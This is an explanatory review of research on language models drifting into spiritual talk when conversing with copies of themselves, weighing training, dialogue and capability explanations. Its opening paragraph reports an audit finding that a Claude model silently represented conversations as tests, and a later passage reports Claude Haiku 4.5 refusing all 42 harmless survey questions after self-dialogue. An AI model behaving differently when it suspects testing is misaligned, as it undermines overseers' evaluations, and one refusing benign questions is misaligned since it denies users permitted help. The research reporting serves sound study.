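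Some newer tools translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct it from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a truthful description, so the team checked these findings with other methods. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

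Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. From preliminary checks of Qwen3 32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this a solid contribution that is in some ways overstated. If the estimate is right, the neurons that produce a particular behaviour in Qwen should be easier to find, but finding the training data that shaped them would still require checkpoints or retraining.

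## A worked case: chatbots that drift into spiritual talk

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, usually begin thanking each other and then drift into spiritual talk. It called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Researchers have since looked for the drift in other companies' models, with other prompts and partners, and at different stages of training, so most of the tests can be applied to this one behaviour and their results combined.

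### What Anthropic found

For its system card on Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or messages describing silence. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this.

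Anthropic's figure of 90% to 100% refers to talk about consciousness, but later accounts often misapply it. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives about 100% as the rate of spiritual bliss, and Ko and Geiping give over 90% for the whole progression, for which Anthropic says only "most". Anyone who used the misapplied figure as a baseline for a rival model would expect too high a rate.

Anthropic also counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5%. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of conversations. Its average of 15 uses per conversation comes mostly from one conversation, which contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals.

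Changing the set-up made a large difference:

- **An option to leave.** When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other by then, but had typically not reached the spiritual phase.
- **A task.** In automated safety tests, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations still reached the state within 50 turns. An open-ended prompt is therefore not necessary, though it makes the drift much more common.
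- **Human users.** Anthropic screened 250,000 early conversations with people and found 1,787 in which Claude expressed extreme happiness. Of these, 3.87% were joyful explorations of consciousness, which is about 69 conversations, or one in 3,600. The measure is different, but the gap is so wide that the conversation partner must matter.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its system card on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. The most common topic varied sharply from model to model.

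| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity (whether its words are sincere or a performance) | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Opus 4's 35% probably counts only each conversation's main topic, and the prompt had also changed, so it does not necessarily conflict with the 90% to 100% from a year earlier. According to Section 7 of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, without collapsing into emojis or bliss.

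If greater ability were enough to cause the drift, the newer models should drift at least as much. But they could have the tendency and have learned to suppress it. Sam Bowman of Anthropic also warns that comparing Claude versions reveals little about where the behaviour comes from, because they differ in their pre-training text, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it.

### The proposed explanations

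Scott Alexander argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that repetition amplifies a slight bias. He compares this to AI image generators, where repeatedly feeding a picture back in often ends in caricatures of Black people. If Claude leans slightly towards warmth, two copies in conversation will each reflect the other's warmth and add a little more.

A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose *x*ₜ measures how spiritual message *t* is, and each reply keeps a fraction *a* of the previous message's tone and adds a constant lean *b*:

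$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b$$

If *a* is below 1, the conversation settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). With a lean of *b* = 1 and speakers who keep 95% of each other's tone (*a* = 0.95), it settles at 20. If they keep only half, as they might when one of them is a person with other things to discuss, it settles at 2. With no lean, it stays at zero. Repetition can therefore explain how a small tendency becomes extreme, but the direction of that tendency has to come from the model or the prompt.

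In the 2025 interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Kyle Fish, who studies model welfare at Anthropic, largely accepted Alexander's account. Bowman thinks fine-tuning teaches models to take conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction, and that 50 rounds of this produce mantras and spiral emojis. Fish was surprised that one tendency dominates so consistently and guessed that it is slightly stronger than the others. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that amplification should make the conversations more and more manic, but they eventually calm down into near-silence. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases instead of following a single path.

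*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that the amplified property may be simplicity, self-reference, certainty or being hard to contradict, rather than warmth. A statement such as "everything is one" is simple, certain and hard to argue with, and a trend towards simplicity would end in silence. Some evidence for this comes from two copies of GPT-5.2 that an experimenter asked to talk about climbing. They gave each other increasingly elaborate advice, then their messages shrank to repetitions of "Grades are local". So conversations can wind down in this way without becoming spiritual.

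The tendency toward spiritual talk may arise, according to nostalgebraist, because developers never fully defined the assistant character, so the model fills the gap with patterns from human writing and post-training. Ko and Geiping take this to mean that, with no human in the conversation, the character defaults to whatever training reinforced most.

Anthropic's character training is another possible cause. If it rewards Claude for being warm, curious and open about its own nature, spiritual talk could be a side effect, much as talk of goblins may have been a side effect of rewarding a nerdy manner. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement, because Anthropic denied only that it trained Claude for the spiritual talk itself.

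A model can call a state joyous without having steered towards it. Opus 4 described the transcripts as positive and joyous when Anthropic showed them to it, but that doesn't show that Claude drifts into spiritual talk out of preference, as some people think. In Anthropic's preference tests, Opus 4 also ranked practical tasks highly, such as writing a guide to a cheap water filter, but copies of the model don't usually turn to that topic in free conversation. The early exits are further evidence against a preference for the spiritual phase, although Fish cautions that they have several possible explanations.

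### Seven models with the same prompt

If the cause is something only Anthropic does, other companies' models should rarely show the drift. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen had seven models from six developers talk to copies of themselves, in five dialogues of 60 messages each. The prompt told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another and was free to explore any idea "that calls to you". The standard dialogues all opened with "Hello!"

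Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each transcript to one of six phases, from ordinary talk through philosophy and gratitude to spiritual convergence and compressed symbols. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted the last two phases as spiritual bliss.

| Model | Developer | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Spiritual bliss |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | Spiritual bliss |
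| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Spiritual bliss |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | Spiritual bliss |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Earlier phases |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | Earlier phases |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | Earlier phases |

The first four models reached the spiritual phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. In one dialogue, GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and then explained how to turn it into a PDF. In another, Grok 4.3 followed a lawsuit about a flood through repeated hearings and appeals.

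The split is not perfect. Leaving out Haiku, 21 of the 30 dialogues reached spiritual bliss, but the four models that usually reach it account for only 20. At least one dialogue by Grok or GPT-4.1 nano must have reached it too.

A Claude model judged transcripts that included its own, and its instructions listed telltale words such as "oneness" and "infinite". A dialogue that dwindles to short farewells can also look like compressed symbols. Lopez-Sola and colleagues partly addressed this by accepting the final phase only if a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had already placed a sustained stretch of the dialogue in phase 4 or above. A judge from another model family would be a useful check, though it would probably also distinguish PDF instructions from meditation.

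DeepSeek V4 Flash may not be independent evidence either, because Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba, but the models it named are later than Qwen3 235B. Copying is a less obvious explanation for Gemini's result, so that result is probably the strongest evidence against a cause unique to Anthropic's models.

### Whether dialogue alone is enough

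Lopez-Sola and colleagues' results fit poorly with their inference that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, "not the characteristics of a particular model or prompt". They infer this because models reach the state from different starting points. But all seven models had the same format, prompt and opening message, and if those were sufficient, all seven should usually have ended up in the same state.

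The study also measures how much the model matters. Lopez-Sola and colleagues turned each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and found the main directions along which the messages differed. The second of these separated spiritual dialogues from the rest. They then calculated the share of the variation along it that lies between models:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the models' averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

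This share was 0.43 over whole dialogues and 0.72 from turn 20 on. Some of that would arise by chance, because averages of a few dialogues always differ a little. If models made no difference, the expected share with 35 dialogues from seven models, and one value per dialogue, would be (7 − 1)/(35 − 1), or about 0.18. The 0.72 is far higher, so which model is talking matters a great deal in the later turns.

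The developer alone doesn't predict the outcome, which differed between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ability doesn't predict it well either, because Google's lightweight Flash Lite reached the state and Grok 4.3 mostly didn't.

Extra dialogues with DeepSeek V4 Flash show that the prompt and opening matter too. All five standard dialogues became spiritual. None of five others did: three opened with an arithmetic problem, and two had prompts that cast the model as a tax accountant, in one case a crooked one. If the set-up made no difference, the chance that the five spiritual dialogues would be exactly the five standard ones is

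$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{1}{252} \approx 0.4\%$$

Even a model prone to spiritual talk therefore needs a suitable opening. Dialogue probably amplifies a tendency that differs between models and that the prompt can strengthen or redirect.

The study's claim about safety also mixes differences between models with differences between states. After talking with themselves, most of the models that had room to improve gave safe answers to harmful requests more often, and the gain was larger after spiritual dialogues. But the spiritual dialogues came mostly from different models than the non-spiritual ones. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a dialogue about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues accept that long, open-ended conversation may explain much of the gain.

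### Where debates settle

Ko and Geiping studied a very different kind of conversation. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, such as social policies, for 20 turns, and examined where the embeddings of the final replies lay. To test whether each model has its own region, they compared its distance from the nearest other model with its own spread:

$$S(A) = \min_{B \neq A} \frac{d^2(A,B)}{W_A}$$

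Here *d*²(*A*, *B*) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of model *A* and one of model *B*, and *W*<sub>A</sub> is the average squared distance of *A*'s endpoints from their centre. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate.

The threshold of 1 is too low, as a little algebra shows. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, **μ**<sub>A</sub> and **μ**<sub>B</sub>. For the nearest model *B*, this gives

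$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

The score can't fall below 1. Two models whose endpoints came from the same distribution would each score about 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The scores alone therefore can't establish that the regions are separate. A low score doesn't prove that they overlap either, because it also occurs when the nearest model's endpoints are tightly bunched.

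Ko and Geiping's other tests are more convincing. The models' average paths began close together and moved apart as the debates went on. They also did so when both speakers were neutral "discussants" instead of arguing for or against, so the debate roles did not create the difference. When the team repeated some debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions each time.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to comment on the conversation it is having. This is a good example of a stable, model-specific habit, because three groups observed it with different prompts. Anthropic found that the model's most common topic was the conversation itself. In Ko and Geiping's debates, it commented on the debate, and other models picked up the habit from it. In one of Lopez-Sola and colleagues' surveys, it refused all 42 questions after its dialogues with itself, but answered every question without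 the dialogue. One of the refusals began by describing what was happening in the conversation.

### Changing the conversation partner

Two different models can drift into spiritual talk together. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 that began with the nature of consciousness and escalated to "cosmic comedy" and melting snowflakes. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that identical copies might lose track of who is who, but that can't explain this case because the models were different.

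The experimenter who ran the GPT-5.2 conversations saw something similar when a Claude Sonnet model talked to Grok. The two invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it, and performed a ritual. At one point Claude remarked that they seemed to be repeating themselves, but the conversation still ended with them exchanging wave emojis.

These are single conversations, and both include a Claude model, so Claude may have led its partner into spiritual talk. Ko and Geiping found that in mixed debates, Claude Haiku strongly drew other models towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn towards the style of others. To test whether one model prone to spiritual talk is enough to make a conversation drift, an investigator could pair Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 nano many times and compare the results with self-play by each model.

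Mixed pairs may repeat themselves less than models in self-play. A reader compressed the experimenter's transcript files, since repetitive text compresses more. Six files of mixed conversations shrank by a factor of 3 to 4, while all but one of the self-play files shrank by a factor of 9 to 57. However, the files may have held different numbers of conversations, and several conversations with similar openings also compress well.

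The experimenter also told one copy of the model to play a human user. With Grok, the talk moved from spreadsheets to fantasy football and video games, in an increasingly frantic style full of emojis. With Claude, it ended in a long, affectionate goodbye. Escalation and drawn-out farewells still occurred, but the cosmic themes did not appear. This fits the idea that repetition makes the conversation more intense, while the situation partly determines its subject.

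GPT-4o's default behaviour differs from what it can do. One reader tried the experimenter's set-up and got long bulleted advice about consulting parents and teachers on educational software. Another ran about 30 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, and most ended in bullet points about technology. None became mystical, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of mystical conversations is about 10%.

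In another conversation, GPT-4o talked to "Fi", one of the "spiral personas" that some users say they have awakened in their chatbots. GPT-4o had no such persona, but it soon wrote about breath, stillness and sanctuary. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* tentatively suggests that such personas are fairly easy to bring out in almost any model, but that GPT-4o is almost the only one to adopt them unprompted with human users. GPT-4o can write mystical text, so its dull default style must have another cause.

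### Checkpoints and surveys

The experimenter also ran self-play at several checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, with five conversations at each.

| Stage | What the conversations were like |
|---|---|
| SFT | Stock assistant phrases, often repeated word for word |
| DPO | Varied, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that kept advancing |
| Early RL | Varied and detailed, including physics and gene editing |
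| RL, step 2,300 | Four of five consisted of short meditative lines, such as "Just being. Together." |

This is weak evidence that RL can produce meditative talk without Anthropic's data or rewards. But four out of five is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%, and the experimenter found no one kind of talk that the released OLMo models consistently drifted into. The prompts may also have encouraged meditative talk. They used phrases such as "Go wherever feels right", and a reader pointed out that all five sounded faintly like hippie talk. Nobody reported repeating the test with the clinical wording the reader proposed.

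The experimenter's theory was that a long conversation between copies of a model weakens the effects of post-training, so the model returns to base-model behaviour. This might explain the verbatim loops, but it doesn't easily explain why meditative talk became more common late in RL.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B using a questionnaire rather than self-play. It asked whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means that events have a purpose. The base model scored within the normal human range on three scales and just below it on "enticing". The post-trained model scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive". Training a model to anticipate harm may make its answers about the world bleaker, though one pair of checkpoints can't show which part of Meta's training lowered the scores.

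Results from the chat models suggest that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to whether it will drift into spiritual talk. Of the eight chat models that answered the questionnaire, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest "alive" score and Qwen3 235B the highest, and both drifted. Dialogue also raised the average score on all four scales. So even if post-training makes Llama less inclined to call the world purposeful, it may not discourage spiritual talk. Running the base and post-trained versions of Llama in self-play, with enough formatting for the base model to hold a conversation, would test directly how post-training affects the drift.

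### The claim of 1,500 conversations

*Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, from a group called Recursive Labs, reports a much larger study of 1,500 conversations between models on three architectures. Its abstract states that the drift appears reliably regardless of the opening, system prompt or model size. It concludes that the drift may be a fundamental property of self-reflection in sufficiently advanced language models.

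The abstract doesn't name the three architectures or give a rate for any of them, so it has no data to support this claim. Later results also contradict the claim. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly don't reach the state, and DeepSeek V4 Flash stopped reaching it when its opening message or assigned role changed.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues took their six phases from Recursive Labs, and their judge had to place every dialogue in one of the six. Their finding that some dialogues pass through these phases therefore does not independently confirm the scheme.

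### Combining the evidence

Three explanations remain plausible enough to compare:

- **Anthropic's own training.** Something that only Anthropic does is necessary, except in models that learned from Claude.
- **Shared training.** Many developers reward warmth and curiosity to different degrees, and dialogue amplifies the resulting lean.
- **Ability and dialogue.** Any sufficiently capable chat model will drift into spiritual talk if it talks to itself for long enough.

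The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses at how likely each finding would be under each explanation. The last two columns show the shared-training probability divided by each of the other two. The table omits Claude Opus 4's own behaviour because all three explanations predict it, so its ratios would be 1.

| Finding | Anthropic's own training | Shared training | Ability and dialogue | Shared : Anthropic's | Shared : ability |
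|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reach the state | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly don't | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o settle on other subjects | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| OLMo's talk becomes more meditative late in RL | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Later Claude models settle on other subjects | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
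| **Product, if the findings were independent** | | | | **6** | **512** |
| **After the discount for dependence** | | | | **2.4** | **23** |

The findings are not independent. The first two come from the same study, with the same prompt and judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts towards both the second and the fifth, and three of the models in the second and third are from OpenAI. If the five findings had an average correlation of 0.25, which is also a guess, the formula for the effective number of models would make them worth

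$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.25} = 2.5$$

independent findings. Half of the evidence is then redundant, so a rough correction is to raise each product to the power 2.5/5, which means taking its square root. This reduces 512 to about 23 and 6 to about 2.4.

If the three explanations started out equally likely, these figures would give shared training a probability of about 69%, Anthropic's own training 28%, and ability and dialogue 3%. The low figure for ability and dialogue is fairly robust, because several capable models settle into other kinds of talk. The case for shared training over Anthropic's own training is much weaker. If copying from Claude or some other overlap raises the probability of the first finding under Anthropic's own training from 10% to 30%, the discounted ratio in favour of shared training falls from 2.4 to 1.4.

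OLMo offers the best chance of separating those two explanations because its data and checkpoints are public. Researchers could run 100 self-play conversations at each checkpoint with a neutrally worded prompt. If the meditative talk again increased during RL, they could search the training data for Claude's writing, remove it and repeat the training. If the retrained model still drifted into meditative talk, that would be strong evidence that a model can develop the habit without Anthropic's influence.
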